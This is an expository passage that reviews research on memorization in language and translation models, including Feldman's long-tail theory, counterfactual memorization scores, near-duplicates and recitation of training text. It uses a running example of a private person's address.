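A label for one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to store and reveals little about the picture. Mara Ellwood's address is part of the example itself, and Feldman's theorem gives no reason to store an example's content. Brown, Bun and colleagues showed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021) that some tasks do force a learner to store almost everything about its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task.

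They designed one of these tasks as a simple stand-in for language modelling. Each subpopulation has a reference string of random bits. An example consists of the subpopulation's number and the start of its string, cut off at a random point, and the learner must predict the next bit. Random errors flip some of the bits. Suppose the string of subpopulation 12 begins 01101, and its only training example is 0111, followed by 1. The fourth bit is an error. A new example may stop after any number of bits, so the learner has to memorize all five, including the wrong one, because it can't tell from a single example which bit is wrong. With several examples, it could take a majority vote on each bit and discard the errors.

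Brown and colleagues measured storage as the mutual information I(X; M | P), the number of bits that the model M reveals about the training data X to someone who already knows the true distribution P. Such a person knows all the reference strings, so the model can reveal only details specific to this sample, such as the positions of the errors. The researchers proved that as a learner approaches the best possible accuracy, its model must contain nearly all of this information about the singletons. For 1,000-bit strings with errors in 10% of the bits, this is roughly 235 bits for an average singleton. The result holds for every training algorithm and type of model.

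The theorem is about information, and a model may contain information that nobody can extract in practice. Brown and colleagues trained small classifiers on artificial data for a second task, in which each class fixed a few bits of its examples and left the rest random. Using only the classifiers' outputs, they recovered on average over 97% of the bits of the singletons. This is a toy case, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes extract the stored details.

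The proof relies on subpopulations with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calculates how much memorization is needed when there are more. In one task, a learner gets n examples from a cluster of d-dimensional points and must then tell new members of the cluster from background points. If the cluster has a Gaussian distribution, any accurate learner must store at least on the order of d/n bits that are specific to its sample. In Brown and colleagues' second task, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/2²ⁿ, so each additional example cuts it to a quarter. In both tasks, the requirement is greatest when there is only one example. Its decline with more examples resembles the decline in memorization that Zhang and colleagues reported for text with more near-duplicates.

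### From labels to next tokens

At each position, a language model acts as a classifier, with the preceding text as the example and the next token as the label. Feldman and colleagues argue that their theory therefore applies to language models. A model represents contexts with similar meanings by nearby points, so natural text forms clusters that tend to share a next token, and many of these clusters are rare. This clustering matters because the theory requires that memorizing one example improve predictions on others. In the general version of Feldman's theorem, if the learner's behavior on one example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation only with strength λ, ignoring the example adds only λ times as much error as it would with full carryover.

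The assumption of one correct label per subpopulation fits text badly. Many dates can follow "The meeting will take place on", and all of them are right in some document. Feldman also counted errors, while language models are trained to minimize negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose a continuation that occurred once in training has a 30% chance of recurring in similar contexts, and no other continuation is as likely. A learner minimizes its expected errors by always predicting that continuation, but it minimizes its expected NLL on new text by giving it a probability of 0.3, since a probability near one would greatly increase the loss in the other 70% of cases. The long-tail argument therefore supports raising the probability of a one-off continuation, but often not far enough for the model to recite it. A home address is closer to Feldman's assumption, because only one continuation is correct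 once a text starts to give Mara Ellwood's address.

A more serious problem for personal data is the assumption that useful cases and outliers look alike. In Feldman's model, a learner can't infer a singleton's frequency from its content, but in text it often can. From other pages, a model could learn that politicians' birth years recur often and chess club members' addresses hardly ever do. A learner that used this knowledge could drop Mara Ellwood's address with almost no loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues concede that their proofs treat subpopulations as independent, which greatly simplifies natural language. They expect weaker results to hold without that assumption, as long as useful and irrelevant information are mixed together and the learner can't separate them. That condition is doubtful for addresses and phone numbers. Ordinary next-token training would probably store them anyway,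 since its loss doesn't depend on whether they will be useful later. If so, the storage is a by-product of the training method, and the theorem does not show that accuracy requires it.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*. They argue that existing theory groups valid but unusual examples with noise and errors, although memorizing the former helps accuracy and fairness while memorizing the latter mainly does harm. Feldman could reply that his argument depends on the difficulty of separating them, since one example does not contain enough information to do it. That reply is sound for a learner with no other information. The survey mentions possible signs of a valid rare case, such as agreement among separately trained models. If these proved reliable, developers could keep the useful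 singletons and discard many of the others.

Other recent theory suggests that Feldman's formula understates the benefit of memorizing singletons, because it counts only improved predictions on the memorized example's own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model in which each example combines a few features. They proved that the model can learn certain features from one appearance each and then predict combinations of them that never occurred in training. They also trained small networks to add up the values of three images, where some characters appeared only once in the training data. Networks that processed each image separately could sum new inputs containing two such characters, provided they had memorized the training data. Networks trained with strong weight decay, which prevented memorization,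 did much worse. A language model might likewise combine facts from two different pages, but Zhou and colleagues did not test language models.

Feldman's subpopulations correspond most closely to documents with few near-duplicates. Rare tokens have no special role in the theorem, and facts stated once fit only with some adjustment. In the directory of ten thousand similar pages, for example, the other entries don't help predict Mara Ellwood's address. To apply the theorem, we have to treat each person as a separate subpopulation, whose frequency is the share of future text that gives that person's address. This share is tiny for most private people, so they are outliers.

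The theorem also compares learners with the best possible one, but it does not predict how close any particular model comes. Experiments with artificial languages, described later, likewise found that optimal learning comes with some memorization. A language model that goes through its data once, with dozens of training tokens per parameter, may be far from optimal. It could fail to memorize many useful singletons, and only measurements on trained language models can show how many it memorizes.

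## The 400-model experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained 1,200 small language models, 400 on each of three text collections, to measure how much individual documents affect a model. They released the paper in 2021 and published the final version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

### The score and its estimator

Let D be a collection of documents, A a training procedure and M(f, x) a measure of how well a model f predicts document x. The counterfactual memorization of x is

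mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

where S is a random subset of D and A(S) is the model that comes out of training on it. Each expectation averages over the choice of subset and over the chance events in training, such as the random starting parameters. Feldman's score for labels compares a full data set with the same data set minus one example. Averaging over random subsets gives a slightly different quantity, but one that researchers can afford to estimate.

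The estimate uses the method Feldman and Zhang applied to images. Each model trains on its own random subset of D. For a given document, the IN models are those whose subset contained it, and the OUT models are the rest. The estimated score is the IN models' average performance on the document minus the OUT models' average.

Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy as M. They gave the model the true preceding tokens, checked whether its most probable next token was correct, and averaged the results over the document. A score of 0.25 therefore means that models trained on the document correctly predict, on average, 25 more of every 100 tokens than models that were not trained on it.

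The table shows invented results for eight models that each trained on a random quarter of the data.

| Model | Chess club's page in training? | Accuracy on it | One bakery page in training? | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.70 | no | 0.90 |
| 2 | no | 0.40 | no | 0.85 |
| 3 | no | 0.35 | yes | 0.90 |
| 4 | no | 0.45 | no | 0.90 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | no | 0.85 |
| 6 | no | 0.40 | yes | 0.90 |
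| 7 | no | 0.30 | no | 0.90 |
| 8 | no | 0.50 | no | 0.90 |

For the chess club's page, the IN models (1 and 5) average 0.65 and the six OUT models average 0.40, which gives a score of 0.25. For the bakery page, the IN models (3 and 6) average 0.90 and the OUT models average 0.88, so the score is only 0.02. The OUT models did almost as well on this page because they had trained on others like it. Both scores come from the same eight models, which could also be used to score every other document in the collection.

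### Why one pair of models is not enough

Comparing just one model trained with the document and one trained without it is unreliable, because a single document changes a model so little that the differences between any two training runs can hide its effect. In the table, comparing only models 5 and 8 would give the chess club a score of 0.10, while comparing only models 1 and 7 would give 0.40. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that one pair gives an unbiased estimate if each model trains on a random half of the data, but the estimate includes all the noise from that one split and those two runs.

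Leaving out one document at a time also requires a lot of training. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, did it for 50 Wikipedia passages and had to train 50 extra models, each with 124 million parameters, for every random seed. Feldman and Zhang calculated that scoring n examples this way with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of n/σ² training runs, or about 200 million runs for two million documents and a σ of 0.1. Using random subsets takes only on the order of 1/σ² runs, however many documents there are. Feldman and Zhang also tried training an image network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, but this failed completely to find the memorized images.

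They proved a limit on the error of the subset method. With t models, and p as the smaller of the shares of data that each model includes and leaves out, the expected squared error is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

For 400 models and subsets of 25%, this comes to 0.014, so the typical error is at most about 0.12. An error that large would make most rankings of documents useless. But the bound allows for all-or-nothing outcomes, like a single label, and accuracy over a whole document varies much less from run to run.

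Zhang and colleagues therefore checked how stable their rankings were. They split the 400 models into separate groups, ranked the documents with each group and compared the rankings. The rankings varied a lot with six models per group, but by 96 the rank correlation was levelling off near 1. In each collection, a ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, though this overstates the stability a little because the 192 were among the 400.

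### What the models trained on

The three collections were RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English part of Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles). Zhang and colleagues took the first 2²¹ documents of each, about 2.1 million. Every model had about 112 million parameters and trained on a random quarter of one collection, about 524,000 documents, so a typical document had 100 IN models and 300 OUT models.

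Each model trained on its subset for 60 epochs. Accuracy on unseen documents began to fall at around epoch 5, so the models spent most of their training overfitting. The researchers allowed this on purpose because they needed the models to fit the data well enough to study memorization. By the end, the RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in unseen ones. The gap was also between 16 and 17 percentage points in the other two collections.

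The average score should roughly equal that gap, as with Feldman's labels, so for RealNews it should be about 0.165. Zhang and colleagues report that 85% of RealNews documents never scored above 0.2 at any point in training, but only 0.5% never rose above 0.1. After so many passes, training on a document had let the models predict at least one more token in ten correctly for almost every document, and for a minority the gain was large.

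Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it can miss memorization because a token counts only if the model ranks it first. Suppose training on the chess club's page makes each token of Mara Ellwood's address ten times as probable, but the model still ranks none of them first. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the address falls by 2.3 nats per token, yet the address adds nothing to the score. The score is also an average over the whole document. On a page of 500 tokens, a ten-token address that the IN models predict perfectly and the OUT models always get wrong adds only 0.02. The measure is therefore poor at finding one private detail on an ordinary page, though it is good at finding documents that are unusual throughout.

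### Which documents scored high

Zhang and colleagues give examples from RealNews at several levels.

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| A 1937 news report printed entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Greyhound racing tips and results | 0.63 |
| A page mostly in Arabic, with some English | 0.58 |
| A recipe for pork and vegetable soup | 0.58 |
| A report on a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| A report on an arrest in Bahrain | 0.15 |
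| Two notices about newly traded stock options | 0.04 each |

Tables, lists, text in capitals, and text in several languages generally scored highest. Reports of particular events, the researchers' main interest, scored next highest. Text from templates scored lowest. The two stock notices share nearly all their wording and differ mainly in the company, the dates and the prices.

Websites differed in the same way. Documents from the United Nations Digital Library, many of them multilingual, scored high, as did television listings, car advertisements and Chinese Wikipedia pages. A site with a page for every US postal code scored very low. So did a news commentary site that often quotes other outlets, probably because the quoted passages also appear elsewhere in the data.

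From such examples, Zhang and colleagues concluded that less frequent tokens, like foreign words and words in capitals, tend to cause high memorization. They based this on looking at documents and websites, and did not compare token counts with memorization scores. The examples also differ from ordinary English in other ways. Greyhound results consist largely of digits, which are common tokens, in an order that nothing else in the data predicts. That unpredictability, discussed earlier, would explain their memorization at least as well as rare tokens would.

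Scores peaked for documents of intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents, many of which were badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the IN models could not predict them well after 60 passes. Documents with unusual tokens therefore do not always score high.

Some of the peak comes from arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues measured how easy a document is by adding its IN and OUT accuracies, and measured memorization by subtracting the OUT accuracy from the IN accuracy. Both accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so if they add up to 1.8 or 0.2, they can differ by at most 0.2. The difference can be near 1 only if the sum is near 1. The researchers repeated the analysis with the logit of the accuracy, log(a/(1 − a)), which has no upper or lower limit. The ranking of documents stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95.

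The hardest documents scored low because these small models failed to learn them, not because of the arithmetic. A document that OUT models predict with an accuracy of 0.1 could in principle reach 0.9 in the IN models, which would make it one of the most memorized. A larger model might have learned the hardest documents.

### The effect of near-duplicates

To test the link with duplication, Zhang and colleagues searched RealNews for near-duplicates. They compared documents by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Two documents counted as near-duplicates if this number was below 30% of the longer one's length. About 38,000 of the 2.01 million documents had at least one. Among these, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

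This correlation is the main quantitative evidence for the claim about rare text, and it is fairly modest. Its square is 0.15, so a linear relation with the number of near-duplicates explains only about 15% of the variation in scores. The correlation also covers only the 1.9% of documents that have near-duplicates. The other 98% are equally rare by this criterion, yet some score above 0.6 and others around 0.15. Having few near-duplicates makes a high score possible, but whether a document gets one depends on other features of its text.

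The size of the training subsets also affects how the score changes with the number of near-duplicates. Each near-duplicate had a 25% chance of being in a given model's training set. For a document with one near-duplicate, 75% of the OUT models therefore trained on no copy, and its score could stay high. With five near-duplicates, that share falls to 24%, and with ten it falls to 6%. If the models had trained on 90% of the data, most OUT models would have trained on even a single near-duplicate, and scores would have dropped with far fewer near-duplicates.

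Zhang and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates, about 3% of the documents, from C4 did not significantly change the distribution of scores. The cleaned version still contained many similar pages. For example, one alumni website had generated placeholder pages for many people, each with the same text of just over 70 words around the person's name and high school. Four of these pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

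They closely resemble the directory in which Mara Ellwood's address might appear, and they show that a page can score low even when a model has memorized details about the person named. Each page gives the name six times, so a model needs to memorize only the first mention and the name of the school, and can copy the name after that. If these make up five tokens in a hundred, the page could hardly score above 0.05 even if the IN models had learned both perfectly. The document's score therefore depends very little on whether the model knows which school this person went to. A better test would compute the score on the personal tokens alone.

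### Counterfactual influence

A memorized document matters more if it changes what the model predicts elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the counterfactual influence of a training document x on another text x′ as

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∉ S]

To calculate the influence of x on x′, one sorts the 400 models by whether they trained on x and compares how accurately the two groups predict x′. This requires no further training. The memorization score is the special case where x′ is x itself, so it measures a document's influence on itself.

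For most texts in the validation set, which no model had trained on, each training document had an influence close to zero. The models' performance on these texts came from patterns that many documents share. For a few texts, though, performance depended heavily on one document or a handful. In RealNews, the training and validation texts in the pairs with the highest influence were almost identical. In one pair, the same article about an archaeological dig in Israel appeared in both sets, under web addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". The training copy's influence on the validation copy was 0.378, equal to its memorization score because the texts were the same.

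Pairs of news reports on the same story showed smaller effects. Two websites carried nearly the same agency report about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI, and training on one copy raised accuracy on the other by 0.12. For two slightly differently worded reports on an ice hockey game, the increase was 0.07. For two articles about a recall of turkey meat, one much more detailed than the other, it was 0.04. The researchers could see no connection between the documents in pairs below 0.02.

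Documents with low memorization scores had little influence on any validation text, as expected, since other documents contain the same information. But influence also dropped sharply for documents with memorization scores above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of these are low-quality text, which a model can learn only by memorizing and which doesn't help it with anything else. In Feldman's terms, they would be outliers rather than useful rare cases. Another possible reason is that the validation sets were much smaller than the training sets, so they may have contained no text similar enough for a memorized document to influence.

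This only weakly supports the idea that memorizing rare text makes a language model better at new text. In most of the clear cases of influence, the influenced text was a copy or rewrite of the training document, and a model can reproduce part of an article it has already seen without learning much about news. Zhang and colleagues expect that more capable models would also show strong influence between documents with the same meaning but different wording. They suggest testing this with old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article.

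They also applied the measure to 24,576 articles written by Grover, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that had trained on all of RealNews. One article gave the exchange rates of the Azerbaijani currency for 15 April. Its strongest match, with an influence of 0.18, was a real report giving the rates for 15 March. The highest values for Grover's articles were about half as large as those for the validation set. The sample was small, and Grover had trained on many documents outside the two million under study. The influence was also measured on the 400 small models, which predict Grover's article better after training on the March report. This makes the report a plausible source, but it doesn't prove that Grover used it.

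Influence can also show how near-duplicates affect a document's score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. One thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions, each with five versions of its answer, four of which had one token replaced at random. The researchers calculated influence, measured as the drop in loss, for every pair of records.

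Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, about nine times as much as training on the next most influential record did. For a record with near-duplicates, the reduction was only 0.50, and the next most influential record lowered the loss by nearly as much. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more closely. Their output scored 0.36 for textual overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique answers. As with the bakery's slogan, each copy's low score understates how much the model has stored. Adding up the influence of the whole group would give a better estimate.

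### Counterfactual scores in machine translation

Researchers have also used the measure on translation models, which learn from pairs of sentences. Earlier in 2021, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, trained ten models with 42 million parameters on random subsets of 160,000 German-English pairs. A sentence scored high if models trained on it translated it much better than models that weren't. The researchers then tried adding common words, one at a time, to the start of the 100 highest-scoring sentences and 100 random ones. At least one such word made the model produce something almost unrelated to its earlier translation for 51 of the high-scoring sentences, but for only one of the random ones.

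The size of the gap depended on how the researchers measured performance. The figures of 51 and 1 come from a score for partial overlap with the correct translation. When they counted only exact matches, the figures were 8 and 4. Each sentence was missing from fewer than four of the ten training sets on average, so individual scores were noisy. But the contrast remained when the researchers kept only sentences that were missing from more of the training sets.

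Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) worked on a larger scale in *Memorisation Cartography*, with a million sentence pairs for each of five languages. For each language, they trained 40 models for 100 epochs on random halves of the data and measured performance by the probability of the correct translation. Scores from one set of 20 models correlated at 0.94 with scores from another 20.

They also measured the link between rare tokens and counterfactual memorization, which Zhang and colleagues had only observed. Pairs tended to score higher when the least frequent word in the correct translation was rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.46 between frequency and score. Scores also tended to be higher when the tokenizer split words into more pieces (0.40 for the original sentence and 0.37 for the translation) and when the original sentence was longer (0.26). These figures support the link, but it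 may not be equally strong in language models. A translation model always has the original sentence to work from, while a language model must predict an address from whatever precedes it.

Extreme cases scored low, as they had in English web text. Some translations belonged to a different sentence, and their scores stayed low because the models still predicted them badly after 100 epochs. Dankers and colleagues write that the score highlights "what models can memorise in a reasonable amount of training time".

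Their results fit Feldman's theory better than the influence pairs from RealNews do. When they removed groups of sentence pairs and retrained, translation quality generally fell most when the removed pairs were high-scoring. The harm was greatest for improbable tokens, as expected if the model learns about the long tail from these pairs. But the model was also more likely to produce unrelated output for these pairs when the researchers inserted a stray word, which agrees with Raunak and colleagues. Memorizing a rare example can thus improve a model in general and still leave it unreliable on that example.

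Developers often train a small "student" model on a large "teacher" model's translations. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that students reproduced more of the original training data than models of the same size trained on it directly. However, the sentence pairs with high counterfactual scores in the teacher did not stand out in what the students reproduced.

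### How far the results carry

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models and data sets were orders of magnitude smaller than those of modern systems, and that they used mostly English text and did not test programming code. They also note that they made only a preliminary study of how scores change during training.

The number of epochs is probably the most serious limit on the claim about rare text, because a model trained 60 times on a page that occurred only once in its data. Scores rose steadily with more epochs, apart from noise and some early instability. For 59% of RealNews documents, the score never dropped from one measurement to the next, and the number of strongly memorized documents grew throughout. The high scores therefore show that a small model can store rare documents when it trains on them repeatedly, but not how much a model stores from a single pass. The steady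 rise suggests that it would be far less.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. Dankers and colleagues expect larger models to memorize more, and a larger model might learn some of the difficult documents that these models could not. But it would also predict more of a document without having trained on it, which lowers the highest score the document can reach. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten data sets, and the losses of both sizes generally rose and fell together as the data changed. This is some evidence that small models can stand in for large ones, but the experiment changed the whole data set each time, not one document. Their smallest models, with 40 million parameters, also matched the large ones less well on two sets of factual questions, and factual detail matters most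 in a case like Mara Ellwood's.

There is little evidence on other languages. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) calculated counterfactual scores for medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian. Most were close to zero in all four languages, with a few French sentences above 0.15. But their models only had to sort sentences into nine groups by length. A model can learn to do that without storing anything about a sentence beyond its length, so the low scores are weak evidence of how language models memorize text in these languages.

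In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) adapted the definition to a yes-or-no test for code. A model has memorized an example if it completes the code almost exactly as in the training data and a control model that never trained on the example does not. This excludes easy completions, such as the closing bracket after "range(10". Training a separate control for every example would have taken too much compute, so they used a single control that had trained on none of the tested examples.

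Using a single control model saves a great deal of computing but changes what the test measures. Some of their examples contained invented file paths that included people's names, and each path appeared in about 15 examples. The control model had trained on none of these, so a path that the main model learned from all 15 counts as memorized. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, most OUT models would have trained on some of the other 14, so each example would have scored much lower. A single control is therefore better at showing that a model has stored a repeated secret, but it can't show how much the model learned from any one example.

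## Frequent and rare strings compared

The same six researchers reported in one paper that counterfactual memorization falls as duplication rises and showed in another that language models mostly recite text that occurs often. The two findings are compatible because recitation depends on what the finished model predicts, while the counterfactual score depends on how much training on one document changed the model's predictions.

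### Duplication and recitation

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs repeated 61,036 times in C4, a web dataset that Zhang and colleagues also used. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, so the sentence presumably survived inside longer paragraphs that differed elsewhere. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on C4 generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens were in passages copied from the training data. Training on deduplicated data cut this copying about tenfold without making the model worse at predicting new text.

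Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how much more often models reproduce training text that is repeated. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared in the output. A model that sampled directly from its training data would produce a sequence that appears ten times in the data ten times as often as one that appears once. The models they tested produced it about 1,000 times as often, and they very rarely produced sequences that appear only once.

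Kandpal and colleagues left this steep rise for future study, but part of it may come from multiplying probabilities across tokens. If a 100-character string has 25 tokens, each token needs to be only about 32% more probable for the whole string to be a thousand times more probable, since 1.32²⁵ is roughly 1,000.

They also tested whether membership inference could separate the copied sequences from the rest of a model's output. For sequences that appeared once in the training data, the methods did hardly better than chance overall. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of new sequences, the best method identified 10% of the single-copy sequences, compared with up to 60% of heavily repeated ones.

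Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted the GPT-Neo models with passages from their training set, the Pile, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages continued exactly rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of times the passage appeared in the training set, up to about 900 copies. The models seldom reproduced strings that occurred only a few times.

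They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of them correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2 serves here as a rough OUT model, but the comparison removes every copy of a passage at once, along with the rest of the Pile. Measured this way, a model's ability to recite much-repeated text depends heavily on its training data, as it would for the bakery's slogan if every page containing it were removed.

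### The same two texts under both measures

Suppose the bakery's slogan appears in a 50-token advertisement, and Mara Ellwood's address appears in a 50-token notice from the chess club. The accuracies below are invented, and the chance of recitation is calculated as if the tokens were independent.

| | Advertisement | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per token, IN models | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy per token, OUT models | 0.97 | 0.15 |
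| Counterfactual score | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Chance that an IN model gets all 50 tokens right | 0.36 | 5 in 10¹⁸ |

The notice has thirty times the counterfactual score of the advertisement, but only the advertisement has a real chance of being recited in full. The score is the IN accuracy minus the OUT accuracy, while the chance of reciting 50 tokens is the IN accuracy raised to the 50th power. A model needs 98.6% accuracy per token to have an even chance of reciting all 50. Training on a text can therefore greatly raise a model's accuracy on it and still leave that accuracy far below 98.6%.

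The chance of getting a whole string right depends heavily on its length. If only ten tokens have to be right, a per-token accuracy of 0.45 gives a chance of about 1 in 2,900. The true chance for a given text may be much higher or lower than this product, because real tokens aren't independent. A model tends to get the ordinary words right every time and the house number wrong every time.

### Three strings from an artificial language

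The true probability of a string in natural text is unknown, so Ghosh and colleagues used formal languages, in which fixed rules generate every string with a known probability. In their main example, one rule generates the block 312 with 95% probability or 123 with 5% probability, and higher-level rules set the order of the blocks in a similar way. A frequent string follows the likely option almost everywhere, while a rare string contains several unlikely choices. All strings consist of the digits 1 to 9, so rare strings contain no rare tokens.

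The experiment compared three strings of decreasing frequency. For each string, Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was fine-tuned once on data that included the string at its usual frequency and once on data without it. Under a recitation-style measure, a string counted as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold of 0.2. The most frequent string reached that threshold at epoch 6, the middle one at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. Under the counterfactual measure, memorization starts when the loss with the string in training drops below the loss without it. By this measure, memorization started earliest for the rarest string and latest for the most frequent one.

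The frequent string crosses the fixed threshold early because the model trains on it more often in each epoch. But the model would also learn most of that string from other strings. A model that had learned the language perfectly would give every string its true probability f, so a string's negative log-likelihood (NLL) would be −log f even if it had never occurred in training. That is 4.6 nats for a string with a probability of 1 in 100, and 9.2 nats for one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Leaving out the frequent string therefore makes little difference at first, and its losses with and without training on it separate late. Few other strings contain the rare string's unlikely combinations, so its losses separate early.

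Leftover copies explain the bakery slogan's low score, but they can't explain the reversed order, because Ghosh and colleagues removed every copy of each string. In a formal language, a string is frequent because the rules make it predictable, whereas the slogan is frequent because people copied it, and a model trained on none of the copies would predict it badly. The experiment is therefore more informative about text that is common because it is ordinary, such as "Thank you for your email", than about slogans, licences and other text that spreads by copying.

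The reversal did not always occur. In a second language, memorization of the two rarer strings started at the same epoch under the counterfactual measure, and Ghosh and colleagues say that the order depends on the language. They also found that the measures disagreed for English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text. But they chose those strings by the model's initial loss, not by frequency, so those tests don't show whether rare natural text is memorized first.

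### Contextual memorization

Ghosh and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, contextual memorization, which gave the same reversed order in the main example. It compares the model's loss on a string with the lowest loss that a model reaches at any epoch without training on that string. At epoch e, the two scores are

counterfactual = (OUT loss at e − IN loss at e) / OUT loss at e

contextual = (lowest OUT loss − IN loss at e) / lowest OUT loss

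and either score is zero until its numerator becomes positive. The difference matters because the OUT loss usually falls while the model learns the language and then rises as it overfits to other strings. These invented losses show the effect, with a lowest OUT loss of 1.00.

| Epoch | IN loss | OUT loss | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
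| 5 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

At epoch 5, training on the string already lowers the model's loss on it, but not below the lowest loss the OUT model eventually reaches by learning from the other strings. At epoch 20, part of the counterfactual score comes from the OUT model getting worse. Contextual memorization uses the lowest OUT loss, which is never higher than the current one, so it never starts earlier or scores higher than counterfactual memorization.

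The models in the 400-model experiment spent most of their training overfitting, so some of each document's score must reflect the OUT models' falling accuracy. A contextual score, which compares the IN models' accuracy with the OUT models' best accuracy at any epoch, would be lower.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the most frequent 10% of strings with the least frequent 10%. Under the fixed threshold, the model memorized the frequent strings more. Under the other two measures, the groups scored almost the same, which falls short of showing that models memorize rare text more. This may be partly because both measures divide by the OUT loss. A drop from 3.0 to 1.0 and a drop from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore each score 0.67, although the first is ten times as large in nats. Zhang and colleagues subtracted without dividing. A plain difference in loss would probably favour the rare strings more.

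### Memorization at the point of best learning

Feldman's theorem concerns the best possible learner. Ghosh and colleagues looked for a similar effect in practice by measuring how much a model had memorized at the epoch when its average loss on new strings was lowest. By then, nearly all training strings had positive counterfactual and contextual scores in a high-entropy language, whose strings are hard to predict, as did a sizable share in a low-entropy language. Under the fixed loss threshold of 0.2, however, no strings counted as memorized in the high-entropy language, while almost all did in the low-entropy one. A single threshold can't suit both languages, because a loss of 0.2 is easy to reach for predictable strings and very hard to reach for unpredictable ones.

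They conclude that some memorization is unavoidable when a model learns a language optimally, but the experiments support a narrower claim. Any score above zero counts as memorization here, so "nearly all strings" may include many that the model stored only slightly. Because the strings reach their best loss at different epochs, any single stopping point comes too late for some of them.

Their remedy shows that ordinary training causes more memorization than necessary. After each epoch, they measured the share of test strings whose loss had risen, then left the same share of training strings out of the next epoch, starting with those the model predicted best. They put a string back if its loss rose again. This reduced contextual memorization at the best epoch, while the average loss on new strings usually stayed about the same or fell. Removing duplicates worked less well, since one string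 can be much easier to memorize than another even if each occurs once.

The measures also diverged as the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings. The model predicted new strings better and more training strings fell below the fixed threshold, but counterfactual and contextual memorization decreased. With more data, the model could better predict a left-out string from the rest.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

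*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the texts that models reproduce into three groups. It studies Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and counts a text as memorized if a model given the first 32 tokens reproduces the next 32 exactly.

A model recites a text that has at least six duplicates in the training data, such as a software licence or a Bible verse. It reconstructs a text that follows a simple pattern, such as a count or a repeated phrase, which it could complete without having trained on that text. It recollects any other text it reproduces, which has few duplicates and no obvious pattern.

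Recitation made up most of the memorized text in every model, but recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorized texts in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Prashanth and colleagues remark that little recitation or reconstruction might count as memorization under a counterfactual definition. Recollected texts are therefore the most likely to be both extractable and counterfactually memorized.

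Even recollected text may be rare only in its exact wording. Much of it was legal or religious writing, and the researchers suspect that the model had memorized small differences between versions of widely quoted passages. An unusual translation of a psalm, for example, may be a rare sequence but still have many near-duplicates, which would lower its counterfactual score.

Texts with few duplicates were less likely to be reproduced exactly if they contained rare tokens. In translation models, however, Dankers and colleagues found that texts with rare words tended to have higher counterfactual memorization scores. Both can be true, because training on a text can greatly improve the model's prediction of a rare token, but exact reproduction still fails if the model gets that token wrong.

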